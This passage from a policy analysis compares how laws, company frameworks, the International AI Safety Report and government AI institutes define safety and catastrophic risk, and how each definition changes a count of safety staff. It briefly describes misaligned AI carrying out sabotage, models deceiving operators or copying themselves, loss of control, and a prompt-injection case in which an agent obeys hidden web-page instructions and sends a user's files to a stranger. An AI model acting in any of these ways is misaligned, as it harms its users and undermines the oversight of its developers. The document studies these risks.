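- help for well-resourced teams to develop new ones;
- misaligned AI (AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended) in high-stakes settings, where it could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
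- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, including AI itself.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and not in the sense of any statute. The new weapons it describes could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would pass California's threshold but be far less severe than the harms Anthropic describes.

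In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. According to the company's transparency page (Anthropic, 2026), the framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but the page lists these apart from the risks in the framework and in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A count limited to work under that policy would therefore miss work that Anthropic reports under risk identification.

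Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, is a single set of rules covering misuse of models for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as the risks from misalignment and from AI that speeds up AI research. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. It gives no number of deaths or dollars for that harm.

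Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks. For weapons, the tracked level covers attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". In Fearnley and Habli's terms, this widens the policy vertically, by adding milder cases of a harm it already covered. A project that protects only against those smaller attacks would now fit the framework, but would have been hard to fit under the critical level alone.

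### Manipulation as a borderline case

The three companies differ most clearly on manipulation, which could do harm on the scale of a catastrophe but works much like misinformation. An AI system could do enormous damage by persuading millions of people to distrust an election result, but the damage would probably come slowly, through many conversations. It would be hard to say how much of the damage the AI caused, and nobody could measure it in deaths.

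In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were split on the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others worried. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

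A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation back, in the document for regulators. It calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set risk tiers for manipulation, though it has for the other three risks. It believes that monitoring how people use a released model often works better against influence operations than testing the model before release. This is reasonable, since an influence campaign leaves traces in accounts and messages that a laboratory test would not contain, but it does not mean the possible harm is small. If OpenAI is right, monitoring teams will do much of its work on manipulation, and a count of research staff could miss that work.

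Google DeepMind, by contrast, added an exploratory critical level for manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing harm on a severe scale. The company recommends against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could build defences.

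The company also tries to measure the risk of manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers then measured how attitudes had changed and observed participants' behaviour. They assessed both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model tries it). These can differ, since a model could be very persuasive but rarely manipulate anyone, or try often and fail.

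Anthropic leaves manipulation out of the thresholds in its voluntary policy but includes it in its compliance framework. It did not mention manipulation among the risks when it announced that framework in December 2025, but it did in its July 2026 description. The company may have added the risk between those dates or left it out of the announcement.

The hypothetical developer with 400 research staff had 30 people, or 7.5%, working on catastrophic risks. If it also had ten people studying manipulation, the count would rise to 40, or 10%, under the EU Code's list or Google DeepMind's framework. It would stay at 30 under SB 53, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone who publishes such a figure should say whether it includes manipulation, because definitions of "catastrophic risk" differ on this.

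### From a threshold to a research project

SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This number is hard to use to classify research, because a project has no death toll. Suppose a project halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, though in practice nobody knows these probabilities. The project prevents an average of only five deaths a year, but it still counts as work on a catastrophic risk, because the threshold applies to the size of the incident and not to the average benefit of preventing it.

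The person counting therefore has to ask which path to harm the project would block, and whether harm by that path could plausibly reach the threshold. To set its critical levels, Google DeepMind similarly identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. Someone sorting projects can instead start with what a project changes in a model and check whether any of those paths depends on it.

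When counting safety work under the EU Code, it is better to require a specific link from each project to one of the four specified risks than to accept a link to any listed source of risk. The link is obvious for a filter that blocks questions about making a pathogen more infectious. It is less direct but still clear for research on detecting when a model hides its intentions, since a model that deceives its developers is harder to control. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors is a more doubtful case. The Code lists the tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible source of systemic risk, so a generous count could include this work. But the same annex lists the ability to use tools and to process images and sound, so accepting a link to any listed source would make nearly all research on advanced models count as safety research.

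Many projects apply to several pathways at once. For example, a method that stops users from tricking a model past its refusals protects against both weapons questions and requests for racist jokes. The researchers' tests can help classify such a method, since the case for counting it as work on catastrophic risk is stronger if they tested it only on questions about nerve agents than if they tested it only on insults. Careful people will still disagree about some projects, so a published count should record the pathway chosen for each one.

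The table below shows which harms each document names. A "yes" is not evidence of how much work a company does on that harm. The table omits New York's act because its duties don't begin until 2027.

| Instrument | Size of harm | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |
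| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Significant impact on the EU market | Within its wording | Within its wording | Within its wording | Within its wording | Within its wording, as a matter of fundamental rights |
| EU Code, four specified risks | No number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but companies consider it for their own lists |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical | Yes | Through AI self-improvement | No, since April 2025 | No |
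| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without risk tiers | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, no number | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Yes, as misaligned AI | No | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Written to meet SB 53 and other rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
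| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe", with a lower "significant" level for some risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment | Yes, exploratory | No |

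## The three risk categories of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report sets no minimum severity for the harms it covers, unlike laws and company policies on catastrophic risk. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by whether someone causes harm on purpose, the AI fails, or widespread use of the technology changes society. Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three editions, an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The categories have stayed the same, but the list of risks in them has changed a good deal. For example, a developer's work on privacy had its own place in the 2025 list but not in the 2026 one.

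### How each category works

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define malicious use, which they also call misuse, as people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm. It covers crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The harms range from a scammer cloning the voice of someone's daughter to ask for money to someone following a model's laboratory advice to make and release a dangerous virus. Some are grave for the victim but far below any legal threshold for a catastrophe. For example, in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

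Malfunctions are cases where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. They include reliability problems and loss of control. A reliable system does what its developer or user intends, and current systems often don't. They have cited court cases that never happened and told bereaved passengers about reduced fares that did not exist. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

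Loss of control is far more speculative but could be far worse, since some experts think it could end in human extinction. It would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use this ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. Loss of control belongs to the same category as the invented airline fare because in both cases the AI does something its developers did not want.

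Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Nobody has to mean any harm, and no system has to fail. A translation program can put translators out of work precisely because it works well. The harm can again be modest or very large. On one online labour platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% in the months after ChatGPT came out. Some economists argue that AI which outperforms people at nearly all tasks could greatly reduce wages and employment everywhere. (The term has a different meaning in EU law.)

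A category name therefore does not indicate how large a harm is. The Report adds that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it. The lack of a threshold also does not guarantee that the list includes every catastrophe. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both name nuclear and radiological weapons, but no edition of the Report has a section on them.

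### Risks that fit more than one category

Bengio and colleagues call their categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and loss of control illustrates why. They put it under malfunctions because the most common worry is that a system will be misaligned. In a small-scale example of misalignment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal.

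But a person could also design or instruct a system to escape human control, which would be malicious use if that person wanted to do harm. In "passive" loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer their own institutions. This is closer to the systemic risks, and Bengio and colleagues partly discuss it there, under human autonomy. A developer would need to do different work to prevent each of these, such as developing better training methods against misalignment and better user screening against malicious use.

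Prompt injection also fits two categories. For example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page while booking a hotel follows them and sends the user's files to a stranger. This is malicious use because the attacker acts on purpose, and it is a malfunction because the agent acts against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues describe such attacks in their section on reliability and discuss AI systems as targets in their section on cyberattacks.

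The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists privacy under systemic risks, but its examples fit the other two categories by the Report's own definitions. One example is a model accidentally leaking personal details from its training data, which is a malfunction. The other is a malicious person using AI to infer sensitive facts about someone, which is malicious use. Sorting a developer's projects by the definitions will therefore give more consistent results than sorting them by the Report's headings.

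### The interim report's risk factors

The Report began as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which 75 experts put together in about six months. It already had the three categories and thirteen risk sections, which covered nearly the same subjects as the 2025 edition. The main difference was that the 2024 edition had a fourth heading, "cross-cutting risk factors".

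A cross-cutting risk factor is a condition that contributes to several risks. Bengio listed seven technical factors:

- general-purpose AI has so many uses that nobody can test them all;
- developers understand little of how their models work inside;
- systems can act on goals that nobody intended;
- a faulty system can reach a very large number of users quickly;
- methods for assessing risk are immature;
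- developers cannot prevent even openly harmful behaviour in all circumstances;
- some developers are building systems that act with less human oversight.

The four societal factors were competition between developers, regulation that lags behind the technology, a lack of transparency that makes it hard to decide who is liable for harm, and the difficulty of tracking how people train and use models.

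None of these factors is itself a harm, but competition, for example, may lead a company to cut short its tests for weapons knowledge, bias and privacy leaks. The distinction between factors and harms is useful for counting safety work, because much of that work addresses a factor. Research on what happens inside a model may not address any particular risk, but its results could help with several. A count limited to projects tied to a named risk would leave this research out.

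The separate heading disappeared in 2025. Much of its content moved to the chapter on risk management, as technical and societal "challenges", and stayed there in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition added one new subject outside the three categories, open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio described the way a company releases a model as an important factor in evaluating many risks, which is close to the interim report's idea of a cross-cutting factor. The section on open-weight models also moved to risk management in 2026.

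Some contributors wanted the interim report to cover more. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that he wanted the next edition to include more on the environment and on the "AI divide", meaning unequal access to AI's benefits around the world. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the expert advisory panel, asked for an assessment of AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information people receive. Seoighe also called it a significant omission that the interim report did not discuss human-rights assessments before companies build and deploy AI systems. The 2025 edition covered some of these topics in more depth. Its section on the environment, for example, was 11 pages long, up from fewer than two in the interim report.

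### From thirteen sections to eight

The 2026 edition reversed that expansion. The table matches each risk section of 2025 with its nearest equivalent in 2026.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
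| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | No section |
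| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |
| Total | 13 (4 malicious use, 3 malfunctions, 6 systemic) | 8 (4 malicious use, 2 malfunctions, 2 systemic) |

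Malicious use kept all four of its sections, while systemic risks lost five of their six and gained a new one. According to the page numbers in the two tables of contents, systemic risks filled about 45% of the pages on the three categories in 2025 and about 24% in 2026. The share for malicious use rose from about 30% to about 51%, although its length stayed at 26 pages.

Bias and privacy no longer have their own sections in the 2026 report, but they still appear as examples in the section on reliability. Bengio and colleagues mention "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of hallucination, where a model makes things up. They also describe an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. These examples give little support for counting a whole privacy team's work as safety work, since most of that work may have nothing to do with AI agents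 misusing their tools.

The new section on human autonomy covers people's ability to form their own beliefs and act on them. In one clinical study, after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without the AI. The section also covers AI companions, applications designed for emotionally engaging conversation. Some have tens of millions of users, and some studies have found more loneliness among heavy users. These harms are milder than most that SB 53 or the companies' policies cover, so the 2026 edition did not simply drop the smaller harms and keep the larger ones.

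### Why the scope became narrower

Bengio and colleagues focus the 2026 edition on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They made this change after what Bengio's foreword calls extensive consultation, and they give two main reasons for it.

Uncertainty presents policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where the scientific evidence is weakest, so a careful survey of the evidence is most useful there.

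The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, mentions particular safety risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and also recognises wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The International AI Safety Report has a narrow scope partly because it is meant to complement bodies that assess those wider effects, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to a footnote, the scope is narrower than in 2025, when the Report also covered subjects "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

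The division of labour explains which sections were dropped better than uncertainty alone does, since fairness and privacy are on the Declaration's list of wider effects and fraud is a form of misuse. In 2025, Bengio listed several harms as already well established: scams, sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, biased outputs, unreliable systems, and privacy violations. The 2026 edition still covers the scams, the sexual images and the unreliable systems at length, but has no section on bias or privacy. Privacy was dropped even though the evidence on it was, if anything, among the less certain: the 2025 edition noted that researchers had not found widespread privacy violations from general-purpose AI.

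The "emerging risks" in the 2026 edition also include some that are already causing harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harm from AI-generated media as robust, although they lack good figures on how common it is. A reader who takes "emerging risks" to mean future catastrophes would therefore expect a much shorter list than the Report's.

### Between the broad and narrow boundaries

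The 2025 edition is close to a harm-inclusive boundary. It has sections on four of the five test harms: leaked personal data, misinformation, help with building a weapon, and loss of control. It covers the fifth, the biased hiring tool, only if the tool runs on general-purpose AI. Bengio gave biased hiring decisions as an example of what narrow AI can cause, and left narrow AI out of the Report's scope.

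The 2026 edition has sections for misinformation, weapons and loss of control, but none that covers the biased hiring tool or the leaked data. Its scope is therefore narrower than a harm-inclusive boundary, but much broader than a catastrophic-risk boundary, because it includes fraud against individuals, everyday chatbot errors and effects on jobs. The hypothetical developer with 400 research staff had 60 safety staff on the broad count and 30 on the catastrophic one. The 2026 list would give a count of roughly 40, or 10% of research staff, because it would exclude the 12 people working on privacy and the 8 working on bias.

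A developer could cite "the International AI Safety Report" for either 60 or 40, so anyone who bases a count on the Report needs to name the edition. The change is only weak evidence that experts no longer regard bias as a safety problem. Bengio and colleagues left bias to others for the reasons above, and did not argue that it falls outside the meaning of "safety".

### A criticism from system safety

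Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticised the 2025 edition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), about a week after the edition came out. He argues from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. System safety engineers look for hazards and remove or control them through design and management. They treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, their training and the rules they follow.

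On this view, a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. The 2025 edition's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models together with components such as user interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the user. If a nurse misreads a correct answer because the screen is confusing, examining the model will not reveal the problem.

Dobbe also accuses the field, including the Report, of confusing safety with reliability. A reliable part does what its makers want, and engineers can test for that in isolation. But reliability is not enough for safety. A facial recognition system that identifies people very accurately is more dangerous because of that accuracy when it is used by someone who wants to persecute a minority. Perfect reliability is also unnecessary for safety. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because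 crews can update the forecasts with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

Another objection concerns blame. Bengio introduced malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm", which can arise even when users mean no harm. Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. A developer that knows its chatbot invents medical facts can foresee that some patient will believe one, even if the patient cannot. Calling the resulting harm unintended may shift responsibility to the person least able to prevent it. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

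Dobbe also points out that the 2025 edition doesn't discuss how complete its list of risks is or how the experts chose it. Anyone who uses the list to decide what counts as safety work therefore can't tell from the report whether a risk was left out because of a considered judgement, a lack of time or the experts' own interests.

The brief concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers derive safety requirements from a particular use, such as landing an aircraft, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. For many safety-critical tasks, Dobbe would prefer simpler systems built for the task. If Dobbe is right, counting a developer's safety staff misses much of the work that makes AI safe. For example, requiring a doctor to check every AI diagnosis may prevent more harm than another round of training, but the hospital's staff will not appear in any developer's figures.

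### What can be said in reply

Dobbe's charge that the Report confuses reliability with safety is only partly fair. Reliability was one of thirteen risk sections in 2025, and the Report also covers harm from systems that work well. It classes using an accurate system to persecute people as malicious use, and job losses caused by an effective program as a systemic risk. Dobbe relies on a sentence saying that no current method can "reliably" prevent unsafe behaviour, but the word there describes how well the methods work and does not define safety.

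The criticism is stronger on remedies. The 2025 edition's chapter on risk management, "Technical approaches to risk management", devoted much of its space to ways to train, test and filter models. Bengio did acknowledge this limit in the interim report, writing that political, legal and social measures were outside its scope but "equally important". Dobbe would probably answer that the technical and social parts of a system interact, so nobody can judge one without the other. Dobbe credits the 2025 edition with recognising the need for system safety approaches, but regrets that the executive summary leaves them out.

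There is also a practical argument for testing models on their own. A developer may have millions of customers and can't study each hospital or airline that uses its model. A model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any setting, so it makes sense to fix the problem once, in the model. The argument is weaker for medical advice, where the danger depends on who asks and whether a doctor checks the answer. Tests of a model are good evidence about only some risks, and a count of safety staff doesn't show how many of them work on those risks.

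The 2026 edition partly addresses the criticism. Its chapter is now simply called "Risk management" and includes institutional problems and ways to help society withstand AI-related shocks. The 2025 edition, as quoted by Dobbe, defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", whereas the 2026 glossary refers to causing harm. In discussing loss of control, Bengio and colleagues also consider how critical the deployment setting is, what the system can access, and what it has permission to do. By that reasoning, the same model poses a greater risk with access to cloud computing than as a customer service chatbot.

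The 2026 edition lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer, but this does not prove that the brief caused any of these changes. Bengio and colleagues now also state that their list of risks is incomplete. Their reasons for concentrating on emerging risks explain the general direction of the change better than they explain the choice of these eight risks.

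## How government institutes and summits changed what they cover

Anyone who sorts a developer's work by "the UK institute's definition" of AI safety, or by a summit's, needs to give the definition's date. Between 2023 and 2026, governments renamed their AI safety institutes, the network that links them, and the summits. The work changed with the name in some cases but stayed much the same in others.

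| Body or meeting | First name | Later names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Network of institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (in use by February 2026) |
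| Summits | AI Safety Summit (Bletchley Park, 2023) | AI Seoul Summit (2024), AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025), AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, 2026) |

### The Bletchley Declaration and its critics

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration lists safety alongside human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy as matters that need to be addressed, and calls all of them "critically important". Safety is one concern among several in that list, as it is in NIST's framework.

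The governments then turned to "particular safety risks" at the frontier and set a joint agenda only for these. They agreed to identify frontier risks of shared concern and to build national policies in response. For bias and privacy, they welcomed the efforts of existing international bodies. Disinformation falls between these two groups, since the governments worried that frontier systems might amplify it. The Declaration therefore supports a broad view of which harms matter, but the agenda is better evidence of what the governments meant to work on together.

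In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that UK officials defended the summit's narrow scope by pointing to the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of richer countries. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Indonesia, belonged to none of the three.

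Delegates did discuss bias, job losses and the concentration of wealth, under the heading of AI's spread through society. Frank calls this the most contentious subject of the summit. In a speech at the US embassy on the first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential" for an older man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan. Most of the civil society groups in town had not been invited and met at the British Library instead. Some accused corporate interests of taking over the idea of AI safety, an early part of a wider dispute over the term.

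### The UK institute's first remit

The UK government gave its new institute a broader remit than it had given the summit. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it listed four areas that the first tests of advanced models would probably cover:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or large-scale disinformation;
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy;
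- system safety and security, meaning how well safeguards hold up against people who try to break them;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

This list in effect set a harm-inclusive boundary, although it did not use that term. All five test harms fit it, but the hiring tool would have to run on an advanced model. The government also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

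It is less clear how much of the work on social harms the institute did. In February 2024 it announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts. That November, in a review of its first year, it listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its tests. But the first technical results on its blog, from May 2024, covered safeguards and cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities. No title on the blog from before the renaming mentions bias. Titles are weak evidence, because a test of societal impacts could include bias even if the title didn't mention it.

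### What the UK government said it was dropping

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in Munich on 14 February 2025. According to the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise, quoted in the same release, that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

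Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". In a letter that day to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle said the government would instead deal with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of tackling discrimination, and through separate work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. The UK government was therefore still funding work on bias, but outside this institute and not under the heading of AI security.

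Some outside experts did not accept that nothing had changed. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the original institute had focused partly on misinformation and bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's founding promise supported their view. The Independent recalled that Rishi Sunak had said as prime minister that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, objected instead to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI.

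Both of Kyle's claims can be roughly true if the institute had done little work on bias before then. Its written remit certainly became narrower, but its published work shows much less sign of an abrupt change.

### What the UK institute has published since

Three months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which set out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Neither bias nor privacy has an area of its own. Kyle had announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias, but privacy harms, which were in the 2023 remit, seem to have been dropped without an announcement.

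The last two areas cover many social harms. Societal resilience, which the institute describes as new for 2025, includes overreliance on AI, job losses, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and danger to health from unreliable answers. Human influence includes emotional attachment to chatbots. The institute took on new social harms in the same year that it dropped "safety" from its name.

Since the renaming, the AI Security Institute has published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI models persuade people, how much they raise productivity at work, and how the wording of a question affects sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has also described its work against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The voter study shows that the institute's work includes misinformation, although a reader could easily have taken "freedom of speech" in the press release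 to rule this out. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

However, most of the institute's output is about other topics. Between its renaming and late October 2026, the institute filed at least four posts under "Human Influence" and at least twelve under "Red Team", its label for research that tries to break safeguards or catch models misbehaving. None of these posts mentioned bias in the title.

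Grants show a clearer change. In April 2025 the AI Security Institute announced 20 awards for "systemic safety", including one for a project on the ethics of AI in public services. It had invited the applications in October 2024, before it was renamed. The first fund it created under the new name, announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, also offers grants of up to £200,000, but for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Dating the systemic safety grants by the award instead of the call for applications would therefore attribute them to the wrong remit.

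The institute's remit is also broader than the word "security" suggests. Kyle kept in it the risk of a model escaping control by itself, which a security institute should have little to do with if security deals with attackers, as Lin and colleagues propose. That risk has since become more prominent. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest models and helping to plan for incidents involving AI agents (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The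 institute also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The change of remit would alter the count for the hypothetical developer with 400 research staff and 60 people in safety-related teams. Under the 2023 remit, all 60 could count if "societal impacts" includes dangerous medical advice. Under the 2025 agenda, the medical team counts more clearly, because the agenda mentions danger to health from unreliable answers, but the 12 people working on privacy and the 8 on bias no longer count. With everyone still in the same job, the total falls from 60 to 40, or from 15% of research staff to 10%.

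### The US institute

The American changes began with a revised agreement for research partners. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, which houses the US institute, had sent the institute's partners a version that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The revision is evidence of what the government wanted from outside researchers, but it does not establish that any of them stopped a project. A laboratory could go on testing models for weapons knowledge without calling it AI safety.

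The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name on 3 June in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk reported Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security". The renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look into "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems.

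The examples have more to do with national security than with ease of proof, so "demonstrable" cannot be the whole reason for this selection. A tester can demonstrate bias in a hiring tool fairly easily but cannot fully demonstrate a biological attack. The examples do not include loss of control, though "such as" leaves the list open.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would remain within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

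The tests support MacKenzie's reading more than Carvao's. Under their old names, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the companies released them. In July 2026, under their new names, they did much the same kind of work when they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The choice of a Chinese model fits Lutnick's interest in adversaries' systems, but a single joint test is weak evidence.

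### From Seoul to New Delhi

While the two institutes narrowed their scope, the summits took on more social and economic subjects. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders named innovation and inclusion alongside safety in the title of their declaration. Frontier risk was still central, and 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable. Many of the company policies that now define catastrophic risk follow from that promise.

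France dropped "safety" from the name of its February 2025 summit. The closing statement, the broadest summit text so far, was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and its priorities included access for poorer countries, the future of work, market concentration and the environment. It still listed safety as one of several qualities AI should have. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, the US and the UK declined to sign, and Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety regulation. These two governments had the best-known safety institutes, and the UK renamed its institute the week of the summit.

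India organised the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, around seven themes. One was "Safe and trusted AI", and others dealt with skills, inclusion, science and access to computing resources. Anyone basing a count on "the international summits" would therefore have to choose between the 2023 agenda, which was about misuse and control, and the 2026 agenda, where safety is one of seven themes.

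The focus may next shift back towards control. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027, and Burnham has proposed four principles for it: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks, independent checks, and AI for good. The first three fit fairly well within a definition of AI safety limited to catastrophic risk, but the fourth is too general to settle whether bias counts.

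### The network of institutes

The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name, but it did not replace it with "security". Governments agreed to set up the network in 2024. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides the UK that now have a similar institute. The members use different terms, and Australia's institute is still called the AI Safety Institute.

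The name "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" describes a method and doesn't specify which harms the members measure. The network's discussions in February and July 2026 fit the new name, since they were about good practice in evaluation. An international joint test of AI agents in July 2025 covered fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. The leaks are closer to privacy than anything in the British agenda, so a person who looked only at the national institutes would miss some work on a social harm.

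### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has a body with a much wider scope than any of these institutes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week. Its members come from all five UN regions. They arranged their findings in seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories;
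- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report left several of these subjects largely to bodies like this panel. The two projects still have much in common. Bengio issued a joint message with the journalist Maria Ressa when the panel's report came out, and the panel describes the same evidence dilemma as Bengio and colleagues. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

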